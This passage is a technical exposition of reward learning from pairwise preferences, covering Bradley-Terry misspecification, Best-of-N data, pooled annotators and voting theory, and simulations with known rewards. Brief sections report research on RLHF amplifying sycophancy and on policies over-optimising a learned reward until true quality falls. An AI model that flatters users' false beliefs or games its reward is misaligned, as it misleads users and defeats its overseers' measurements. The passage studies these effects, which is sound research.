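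The converse is about win rates, not how the data were made. Suppose a labeller who follows Bradley-Terry exactly compares pairs of responses from a single model. The winner and loser are not independent, because when the loser is very good, either the winner is even better or the labeller has made a rare error. A reward still fits, so dependence between winners and losers is evidence against the Bradley-Terry form but doesn't rule it out. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a winner that someone produced by editing the loser. Such data may well lack the Bradley-Terry form, though they add that independence is hard to test in data as high-dimensional as text.

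### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When no reward reproduces the win rates, maximum likelihood still picks one. The KL term in the average loss can no longer reach zero, so the fit makes it as small as possible. Up to a constant factor, Pukdee and colleagues write that term as

Average over compared pairs of KL(true win rate ‖ predicted win rate)

The average is over the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair of responses appears in the data, regardless of which response wins. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates in average KL divergence. A pair that makes up 10% of the comparisons gets ten times the weight of one that makes up 1%, and pairs that never appear have no effect on the fit.

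Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) had already written the loss in nearly the same form in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, weighting each pair by how often the developer shows it to the annotator. They proved that if the annotator follows Luce's choice rule, the reward that minimizes this loss is the logarithm of a probability distribution implicit in the annotator's choices. Pukdee and colleagues don't assume that the annotator follows this rule, so their result also covers data that no reward can explain.

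If every response has its own adjustable reward, the model that minimizes the loss predicts the correct total number of wins for each response across the dataset. This follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. The model's predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong as long as these totals match.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The odds around the loop multiply to 8, so no reward fits these preferences exactly. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons. The closest model gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

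If the dataset contains no comparisons of A with C, a perfect fit is possible. A's reward is log 2, or 0.69, above B's, and B's is 0.69 above C's. The gaps add up to 1.39, so the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when in fact A wins 33% of the time. In-between datasets give in-between answers:

| Number of A–C comparisons | Reward of A minus reward of C | Predicted chance that A beats C | True chance |
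|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for each other pair | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| A tenth as many | 1.03 | 74% | 33% |
| None | 1.39 | 80% | 33% |

The labeller is the same in all three rows, and only the choice of pairs differs. Leaving out the A–C pair puts A on top, leaving out A–B puts B on top, and leaving out B–C puts C on top. If a reference policy writes the three responses equally often and λ is 0.5, training on the reward from the bottom row produces a policy that writes A 76% of the time and C 5% of the time, although the labeller prefers C to A. No check on the dataset would reveal a problem, because the model correctly predicts the win rate of every pair in it. Pooling labels from annotators with different but consistent rankings can produce cycles like this one, and so can LLM judges.

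Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on 16 artificial items whose true rewards, between −1 and 1, came from a small neural network. They generated one set of labels from Bradley-Terry win rates. For a second set, they altered the win rates so that no reward could fit them exactly, but kept the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned reward, measured against that closest model, fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the first set and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the second. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. Because the learned reward converged about equally well on both sets, a developer can't use its convergence to check whether Bradley-Terry is true.

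### Rankings and conclusions that depend on the model

If Bradley-Terry is false, the fitted rewards can mispredict win rates for individual pairs, but they still rank the responses by average win rate, at least when the dataset compares all pairs equally often. Of two responses, the one with the higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted total of wins is higher. Predicted and actual totals agree, so its actual total is higher too.

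That protection disappears when a method relies on the model to reduce the number of comparisons. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) simulated ten items with Bradley-Terry win rates, in which the best item beat the second-best 53% of the time and the worst 91% of the time. It replaced a fraction of the win rates with random numbers between 0 and 1, then ran three algorithms that choose their own comparisons to find the best item. Two of the algorithms rely on properties that Bradley-Terry guarantees. Both began to fail after slight departures from the model. As the fraction grew, they needed many more comparisons and often named the wrong item. The third algorithm, which compares each item with random opponents and counts its wins, succeeded throughout.

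The simulation somewhat favours counting, because Heckel and colleagues define the best item as the one with the highest average win rate, which is what the counting algorithm estimates. But they also prove that when win rates stay away from 0% and 100%, assuming a model such as Bradley-Terry reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. The saving can be large when outcomes are nearly certain, because ranking then becomes a sorting problem. The argument for counting does not apply to reward models, because they must score responses that nobody has compared, which counting wins can't do.

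Misspecification can also invalidate a conclusion about what the reward favours. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user holds a false belief, where some responses agree with the user and others correct the mistake. They measure the annotators' bias as the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, over all such pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds are reward gaps, so the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the bias is positive. Without Bradley-Terry, this equivalence can fail. In their counterexample, the bias is positive but the learned reward does not favour agreement.

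Three agreeing responses and one correcting response are enough to produce such a reversal. Suppose the first agreeing response beats the correction 99.9% of the time, the other two each beat it 10% of the time, and the agreeing responses split their comparisons with each other evenly. The average log-odds of an agreeing response beating the correction are +0.84, which looks like a bias towards agreement. But if all pairs are compared equally often, the agreeing responses' fitted rewards average 0.42 below the correction's. Log-odds grow without limit as a win rate approaches 100%, so one near-certain win outweighs two likely losses in the average. The fit instead matches each response's total wins, and a 99.9% win rate adds little more to that total than a 95% one.

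Shapira and colleagues also give a condition under which the original conclusion holds. It assumes that all true and predicted win rates between agreeing and correcting responses lie between δ and 1 − δ. The learned reward then favours agreement whenever the bias exceeds the average error in the predicted win rates divided by δ(1 − δ). If win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, a bias above 0.22 is enough, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55.5%. Allowing win rates as extreme as 99.9% raises the threshold to 20, which no realistic bias would reach.

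### The reward that Best-of-N data produce

In their May 2026 paper, Pukdee and colleagues reintroduce r* and apply the same tools to Best-of-N data, in which the winner is the best of N draws from a base distribution P_base, usually a language model. In the simplest case to analyse, the loser is another independent draw from P_base. The developer discards the pair if the winner and loser are the same response.

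The first step is to find how often each response wins the selection. Let F(y) be the chance that a random draw has a reward no higher than y's, and F⁻(y) the chance that its reward is strictly lower. Response y is the best of N if all N draws are at or below y but are not all strictly below it. Assuming no ties in r*, this gives

P_BoN(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Since the winner and loser are independent, the earlier theorem applies, and the learned reward is

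r(y) = log(P_BoN(y) / P_base(y))

plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt. To see that this keeps the order of r*, note that F(y) − F⁻(y) is just P_base(y). Factoring the difference of two Nth powers and dividing by P_base(y) leaves

P_BoN(y) / P_base(y) = F(y)^(N−1) + F(y)^(N−2) F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)^(N−1)

Every term has a positive coefficient, and both F and F⁻ increase with r*, so a response with a higher r* always has a higher learned reward.

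But r* enters the formula only through F and F⁻, which depend on the order of the responses and how often the base distribution produces them. The size of the gaps in r* has no effect. With four equally likely responses, the rewards are:

| Response | Chance of being best of 2 | Learned reward, N = 2 | Chance of being best of 4 | Learned reward, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1/16 | −1.39 | 1/256 | −4.16 |
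| Third | 3/16 | −0.29 | 15/256 | −1.45 |
| Second | 5/16 | 0.22 | 65/256 | 0.02 |
| Best | 7/16 | 0.56 | 175/256 | 1.01 |

These numbers are the same whether the best response is a correct proof and the other three are nonsense, or all four are nearly identical.

The gaps are finite even though the oracle never makes a mistake, because the pairing itself produces reversals. The loser is a fresh draw, which is sometimes better than the best of the N candidates. In this example, r* ranks the loser above the winner in 29% of pairs when N = 2 and in 13% when N = 4. Under the usual interpretation of Bradley-Terry, the frequency of such reversals would indicate how close two responses are in quality, but here it indicates how often the model writes each response.

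The base distribution therefore changes the spacing too. Suppose the second-best response makes up 70% of the draws and the other three make up 10% each. With N = 4, the learned gap between the best and the third response more than doubles, from 2.5 to 5.4, although neither response has changed. The gap between two responses grows with the probability the base distribution assigns to responses that rank between them.

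This matters for a policy that spreads its probability over several responses. If the developer optimizes the learned reward with a KL penalty of weight λ = 1 and P_base as the reference policy, P_base cancels and the optimal policy is exactly P_BoN. That policy writes the best of the four responses 44% of the time if the data used N = 2 and 68% if they used N = 4, regardless of how much better that response is than the others.

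### Why the usual pairings break the formula

Developers more often take the loser from the same batch of N candidates as the winner, either by choosing at random from the other N − 1 or by asking for the worst. With N = 2, both methods are ordinary pairwise comparison. The winner always has the higher r* under either method, so for any two responses, one ordering never occurs. If A is the better response, P(B, A)/P(A, B) is therefore zero, and no positive h can satisfy the existence condition. As with any noiseless labels, an unrestricted fit widens the gaps between fitted rewards without limit.

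Pukdee and colleagues show that the independent case remains a useful guide. They compare the best-fitting rewards within a convex class of functions that have a fixed bound on their size. Pairing the winner with a random candidate and pairing it with a fresh draw give fits whose reward gaps have an average squared difference of at most a constant divided by N − 1. If the loser is instead the worst candidate, the natural comparison is with the worst of a separate batch of N, and the difference shrinks exponentially with N. The datasets become more alike as N grows because reversals become rarer. A fresh draw outranks the best of N candidates with probability at most 1/(N + 1).

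The gaps in log(P_BoN/P_base) grow roughly in proportion to N, so for large enough N they exceed any fixed bound. The two bounded fits still approach each other, but they may not be close to the formula. The theorem therefore supports only the weaker claim that taking the loser from the same batch does little harm when N is large.

### Wider margins and thinner comparisons

With a limited number of labels, the developer may rank responses incorrectly even if the target reward ranks them correctly. Both papers by Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the difference between two responses' target rewards. If the error in estimating this difference is smaller than the margin, the two responses stay in the right order. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the test pairs. For any two reward functions that the network could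 represent, consider the ratio of their average squared disagreement on the training pairs to that on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio. If it is near zero, two reward functions can agree closely on the training pairs and still rank the test pairs differently.

In simulations for the February paper, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest margins. When labels were few, accuracy rose substantially, especially on pairs whose original rewards were close. In a separate test, they varied which losers appeared in the data and found that connectivity fell when the losers were almost all very bad or almost all very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

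They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Every model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test pairs came from one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, with new labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
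| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but outperforms the two safety-focused datasets, which fits the idea that coverage matters. However, there are only four datasets, and UltraFeedback may have done best just because its training and test prompts came from the same source.

In Best-of-N data, margins grow in proportion to N, as the formula shows, but a larger N reduces coverage because the winners concentrate on the few best responses. When the loser is the worst of the batch, the pairs also become very repetitive. With four equally likely responses, 44% of pairs match the best response with the worst when N = 4, and 98% do when N = 16. At N = 16, only about one pair in 65,000 compares the two middle responses, so the data contain almost no direct evidence about which is better.

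The damage is milder when the loser is a fresh draw, because every response still appears as a loser against the best one. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on connectivity that shrinks exponentially with N in this case, but their upper bound includes a term that doesn't shrink. The theorem therefore allows connectivity to fall steeply but doesn't prove that it must.

### Best-of-N experiments

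The May paper first tests this trade-off on the 16 artificial items, pairing each winner with a fresh draw. With few triplets (a prompt, a winner and a loser), larger values of N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more triplets, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. Connectivity fell as N rose, as predicted.

For a more realistic test, Pukdee and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as r* to choose the winners and label the test pairs. Larger N again helped when there were few triplets. With random losers from the same batch, 2,048 triplets at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at N = 2. Using the worst candidate as the loser worked better than using a random one when there were few triplets, and about equally well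 when there were many. Three other language models gave the same broad pattern, with more variation between runs when there were few triplets.

However, small N never overtook large N on these prompts. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that coverage may matter less here because the test pairs are not spread evenly over all possible responses. So the experiment supports the claim that extra candidates bring diminishing returns, but not the stronger claim that they eventually do harm.

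The paper recommends a large N when labels are the bottleneck and a small N when generating responses is. In the UltraFeedback comparison, the N = 16 dataset needed 32,768 responses and the N = 2 dataset needed half as many. The advice about labels depends on how much work each label takes. Finding the best of N in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons, not about log₂ N as the paper says, which is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 triplets in the N = 16 dataset would require 30,720 judgments, compared with 8,192 for the N = 2 dataset. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick out the best candidate at a glance, as they perhaps can with a grid of images.

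In their last set of experiments, Pukdee and colleagues changed the base distribution by making responses in a chosen band of scores more or less common, using 512 triplets and N = 4. Margins grow when more responses fall between the two that must be distinguished, so generating more responses of the right intermediate quality should improve accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the test is to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring responses helped most and adding high-scoring ones hurt. On UltraFeedback, adding responses in the middle and upper bands lowered accuracy. The researchers attribute this to bunching responses together when the test covers a wide range.

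The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are harder to interpret. The paper recommends generating many nearly correct solutions for reasoning tasks, yet accuracy improved when middle-scoring responses became rarer. The paper suggests this happened because the language model was already strong, so its middle-scoring responses scored about as high as the correct answers in the test. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known.

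GSM8K is also the only dataset here with an independent standard of correctness, and Skywork-Reward-V2 often disagreed with it, scoring some wrong answers above right ones. Pukdee and colleagues excluded these cases by testing only on pairs where the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher than the incorrect one. This filter suits their aim of measuring how well a learned reward recovers the order of r*, but high accuracy in these experiments shows agreement with Skywork-Reward-V2 rather than mathematical correctness.

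## Theorems on pooling annotators who disagree

Suppose each annotator labels according to their own reward function, so the hidden-reward assumption holds for each of them. Developers usually pool the labels without recording who gave which, and fit a single reward function to all of them. The learned function need not match any annotator's reward function or their average.

### Cycles that no annotator has

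Pooled labels can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so each response in the cycle beats the next by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. The win rates match those of the earlier cycle, which no single reward function can express.

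Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study when a reward can be higher for A than for B whenever a majority prefers A to B. They prove that, if there are no tied votes, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences are transitive, meaning they contain no cycles. Transitive preferences rank the responses from worst to best, so each response's position can serve as its reward. Any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so it is enough to check triples.

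Even when all annotators agree on the ranking, their pooled labels can violate Bradley-Terry. Suppose every annotator follows Bradley-Terry, but the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1 for half the annotators and both 3 for the other half. In the pooled labels, A beats B 84% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single Bradley-Terry reward with those rates would imply that A beats C 97% of the time, but in the pooled labels it does so 94% of the time. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that one Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry annotators.

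Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of annotators holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. Cycles are more likely with more responses because one cyclic triple is enough, and a hundred responses contain 161,700 triples. If at least three annotators each rank n responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 as n grows. A similar bound holds if some responses tend to rank higher than others, within fixed limits, but the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

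Real annotators don't rank responses at random, so these figures don't measure how often real labels form cycles. A cycle also doesn't always affect which response ranks first. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. If every pair were compared equally often, a reward fitted to the comparisons would rank the fourth response first.

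Whether a cycle affects a reward model also depends on which responses the model can distinguish. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the avoidable part of the loss into two terms. One measures the preferences the model misses because it treats different responses as identical, and the other measures the inconsistency among the preferences it can represent. A more detailed representation reduces the missed preferences but can expose more cycles. On synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the sum of the two terms was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

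### Majorities and averages

Even without a cycle, pooling can produce a reward that ranks responses differently from their average value to annotators. Suppose 70% of annotators value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average value is 0.7 for A and 3.0 for B. If the labels are noiseless, A wins 70% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward of A exceeds that of B by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

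This changes the trained policy. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and the KL penalty has weight λ = 0.5, the best policy for the fitted reward writes B 16% of the time, compared with 99% for the best policy for the average reward.

Noiseless labels don't reflect how strongly annotators prefer a response, so they would be the same if the minority valued B at 0.1. B's average would then be 0.03, and A would come first on either measure.

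If each annotator follows Bradley-Terry with their own rewards, the noise in their choices reduces A's advantage but does not reverse it. The majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins 51% of the pooled comparisons and its fitted advantage shrinks to 0.05. A's share cannot fall below 51% however highly the minority values B, because the minority already chooses B almost every time.

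The average is arguably the wrong target, because it assumes that a value of 10 for one person means ten times as much as a value of 1 for another, which no set of choices can establish. It also gives more influence to people with more extreme preferences, which is risky. A developer who rejects the average still needs some rule for combining annotators, and fitting a reward applies one even if the developer hasn't chosen it.

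### Borda count and hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies that rule as the Borda count, an old voting method. A response's Borda count is the average chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another response. As shown earlier, a fitted reward ranks responses by this average win rate when the dataset compares all pairs equally often. The theorem also assumes that the labels are unlimited and that each response can have any reward.

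For noiseless labels, the Borda count amounts to replacing each annotator's rewards with percentiles and averaging the percentiles. An annotator's favourite gets the same percentile whether it is slightly or vastly better than the alternatives.

The underlying cause is hidden context, which is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model. In the 70/30 example, the hidden context is the annotator's group. A reward model given the group as an input could learn a separate order for each group, but without that input it has to use the same two numbers for A and B for both groups.

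The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training the chatbot on a reward fitted to the pooled feedback makes it mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

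An annotator's instructions can also be hidden context. The HH-RLHF dataset combines labels for the more helpful response with labels for the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, the one trained on helpfulness labels 52%, and the one trained on both 25%. The pooled model compromises between the two aims, but many other ways of combining the labels would also give an intermediate figure, so the experiment isn't specific evidence for the Borda count.

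Borda counts depend on which other responses are in the dataset. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours 60% of the time. Red beats green every time and blue 40% of the time, so it wins 70% of its comparisons overall and has the highest Borda count. A Bradley-Terry fit predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time instead of 40%. If the dataset leaves out green, which nobody ranks first, blue scores highest.

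The Borda count can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of annotators. The first values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium one has the highest Borda count. The margin is small. If the annotators follow Bradley-Terry, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. A policy with a KL penalty would hardly favour it, but a policy that always chose the summary with the highest learned reward would write only medium ones.

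### Voting axioms

Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual preferences, judge voting rules by axioms that a reasonable rule should satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of these to reward learning:

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers A to B, the learned reward ranks A above B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a ranking that the reward model can express, the learned reward gives that ranking.

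The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, but the colours example shows that it violates pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues prove that the usual fit can violate both axioms when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

A fitted reward function can rank a response Q above a response P even when every annotator prefers P. Suppose responses differ in humour and detail. For 40% of annotators, the reward is humour minus detail. For the other 60%, it is three times detail, minus humour. P has two more units of humour than Q and one more unit of detail, so every annotator values P 1 higher than Q. Suppose also that almost all comparisons are between responses that differ by one unit of humour alone or one unit of detail alone. The funnier response wins 40% of the time, which gives humour a weight of log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The more detailed response wins 60% of the time,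 which gives detail a weight of +0.41. The fitted reward of P minus that of Q is 2 × (−0.41) + 0.41 = −0.41, so the fit ranks Q above P.

This example is simple because some pairs are compared more often than others, but Ge and colleagues' theorem holds even when annotators compare every pair equally often. It also covers a broad class of convex losses, so replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with another standard loss doesn't solve the problem. The theorem shows that failures exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. A network that also learns its features is less constrained than a weighted sum of fixed features.

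Ge and colleagues construct a different rule that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a linear program whose feasible solutions satisfy them and two further majority axioms. These rules follow the majority, so they still favour A in the 70/30 example.

### How much average reward can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average reward a method can lose. A method's distortion is the highest average reward any policy could achieve divided by the average reward the method's policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method's policy may achieve only half the highest possible average reward. The paper assumes that every annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that all annotators follow Bradley-Terry with the same rationality parameter β.

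If each annotator provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) when there are many responses. For a fitted reward without a KL constraint, distortion is at most the square of this bound.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for a fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

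Some populations produce labels that contain no useful information, and this limits every method. Let β = 10, and suppose 4.8% of annotators value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95.2% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. When A is compared with another response, the minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks the other response slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison between two responses has even odds. A's average reward is about five times that of any other response, but the labels can't be used to tell which response is A.

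When β is large, a fitted reward can have a distortion of at least roughly β, twice the minimum possible. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, achieves this minimum.

Reward fitting does much worse when the policy must stay close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their construction, nearly everyone values response C at 1, A at 1/β and B at 0, while a tiny minority values only B, at 1. With β = 10 and a minority of 2 in 10,000, A's average reward is 500 times B's. But if C appears 25,000 times as often as A or B, almost all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C, which both nearly always lose. B loses slightly less often because of the minority, so it gets the higher fitted reward. If the reference policy almost never writes C, the KL constraint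 prevents the trained policy from switching to C, and it writes B instead.

Only an unusual dataset would produce this result, because its comparisons would have to concentrate on a response that the reference policy almost never writes. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy. If developers can choose which responses to pair, rather than drawing each one independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

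These are worst cases, and losses on ordinary preferences may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) simulated one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a method given each person's group memberships.

### What anonymous labels leave undetermined

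Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always rank responses by their average reward across annotators, even with any number of noiseless comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to annotators whose choice probabilities vary continuously with their rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Anonymous comparisons also can't reveal which types of annotator are in the pool. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50. The splits are the same if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, although everyone's second choice is now A instead of B. Full rankings of the three responses would distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes the general result that pairwise labels cannot identify hidden annotator types and that identifying them requires rankings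 of three or more responses.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that the problem exists even for a single pair. A 50/50 split could mean that every annotator wavers, that half always choose A and half always choose B, or that everyone is indifferent and picks at random because the interface requires an answer. A developer might average out the wavering in the first case, personalise the policy in the second, and ask for more information in the third.

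Asking the same annotator twice distinguishes a lasting split between annotators from wavering or indifference. In all three cases, two different annotators disagree half the time. Under a lasting split, each annotator gives the same answer both times, while annotators who waver or pick at random change their answer half the time. Offering an "equally good" or "can't decide" option then separates wavering from indifference. The repeat test overstates lasting splits if annotators remember their first answers and repeat them.

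### Conditions under which the usual fit works

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reinforcement learning from human feedback works so well in practice if it violates these axioms. They answer that annotators rarely label the same pair twice. If exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, though different annotators may label different pairs, the fit satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires any response that beats all the others to be ranked first.

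The proof again uses total wins. With one label per pair, every win rate is either 0% or 100%. Among n responses, one that beats all the others has n − 1 wins. Each of the others has lost at least once, so it has at most n − 2 wins. The unbeaten response therefore gets the highest reward.

Collecting only one label per pair is plausible, because a second label for every pair would double the cost. Labelling every pair is also plausible within a small batch. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of having labellers rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which produces a comparison for every pair in the batch.

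But this guarantee is weak, because the "majority" for each pair is a single annotator. The fit matches the labels in the dataset, which often differ from what most people prefer. Suppose each pair of colours is labelled by one of the five people, chosen at random. Blue is the majority's favourite among the five, but it wins both of its comparisons in only 36% of the resulting datasets. Red wins both of its comparisons in 40%, and the remaining 24% contain a cycle.

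The theorem also assumes that each response has its own adjustable reward, which is not true of a neural network. Dong and colleagues show that a network effectively averages the preferences over responses it cannot tell apart. If two annotators give opposite labels to nearly identical pairs, the effect is much like putting both labels on one pair, and the majority guarantee no longer applies.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental" because it results from a limit on labelling budgets. For datasets with several labels per pair, they recommend replacing the labels with a single majority vote before fitting. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. It satisfies Pareto optimality and the majority axioms if everyone ranks all the responses. Like the other majority rules, it does not help the minority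 in the 70/30 example, where A would now win every comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the usual fit does rank responses by average reward. Each annotator's reward for a response can differ from the average, but these differences must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, with a mild restriction on that distribution's shape. Careless reading might produce such differences, but lasting differences in income, politics or taste would not, because they raise the rewards of some responses and lower those of others in predictable ways.

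## Simulations in which the hidden reward is known

With human labels, r* is unobserved, so nobody can check a learned reward against it. Researchers can get around this by choosing r* themselves, as a function that scores behaviour or text. They use it to label pairs, train on the labels alone, and then score the result with the original function. Pukdee and colleagues used this design in their experiments on 16 artificial items.

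The labels in these simulations come from a fixed, known reward function r*, so a training failure can't be explained by the absence of such a function. A method that works on these labels may still fail on labels from people.

### Game scores as the hidden reward

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task came with its own reward function. They hid it from the learner and used it to answer the learner's queries, always preferring the clip with the higher reward. They then repeated the training with human contractors answering the queries instead.

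The robot experiments used 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels. With 700, the policies nearly matched those trained directly on the true reward, and with 1,400 they slightly outperformed them, probably because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which guides the policy earlier. A learned reward that differs from r* can therefore be more useful for training than r* itself.

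With 700 human labels, training was between half as label-efficient as with the oracle and equally efficient, depending on the task. Only on Ant, a four-legged robot, did human labels do clearly better than the oracle's. The instructions had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less helpful.

On the Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels usually did as well as agents trained on 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 oracle labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the real score. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes a car, so it has little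 to learn from the score, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences from the oracle results could be due to chance.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels did worse than oracle labels because of mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and uneven labelling rates. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) tests the first explanation by adding random mistakes to oracle labels. Mistakes at the 5% to 10% rate of its human annotators made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, so they explain only part of the gap.

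The results on Ant and Enduro came from people applying a somewhat different standard from the oracle's, not from mistakes. Their standard happened to be a better one to learn from.

Some of the instructions describe a standard that no reward function can express. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right and, if the two clips were roughly tied, the one in which its centre was higher. Suppose the robot moves 10, 11 and 12 units in three clips, its height is 3, 2 and 1, and a difference of one unit counts as roughly tied. A contractor who follows the rule prefers the first clip to the second and the second to the third because of height. But the same contractor prefers the third to the first because of distance. The oracle compares the clips' total rewards, so its preferences cannot form such a cycle.

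### Gold reward models and over-optimisation

Written responses have no game score, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model as r*. Researchers call a model in this role a gold reward model. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each learned reward, using Best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

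As optimisation continued, the learned reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target).

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For Best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 at N = 1,000. The gain in gold reward closely followed these formulas:

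Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

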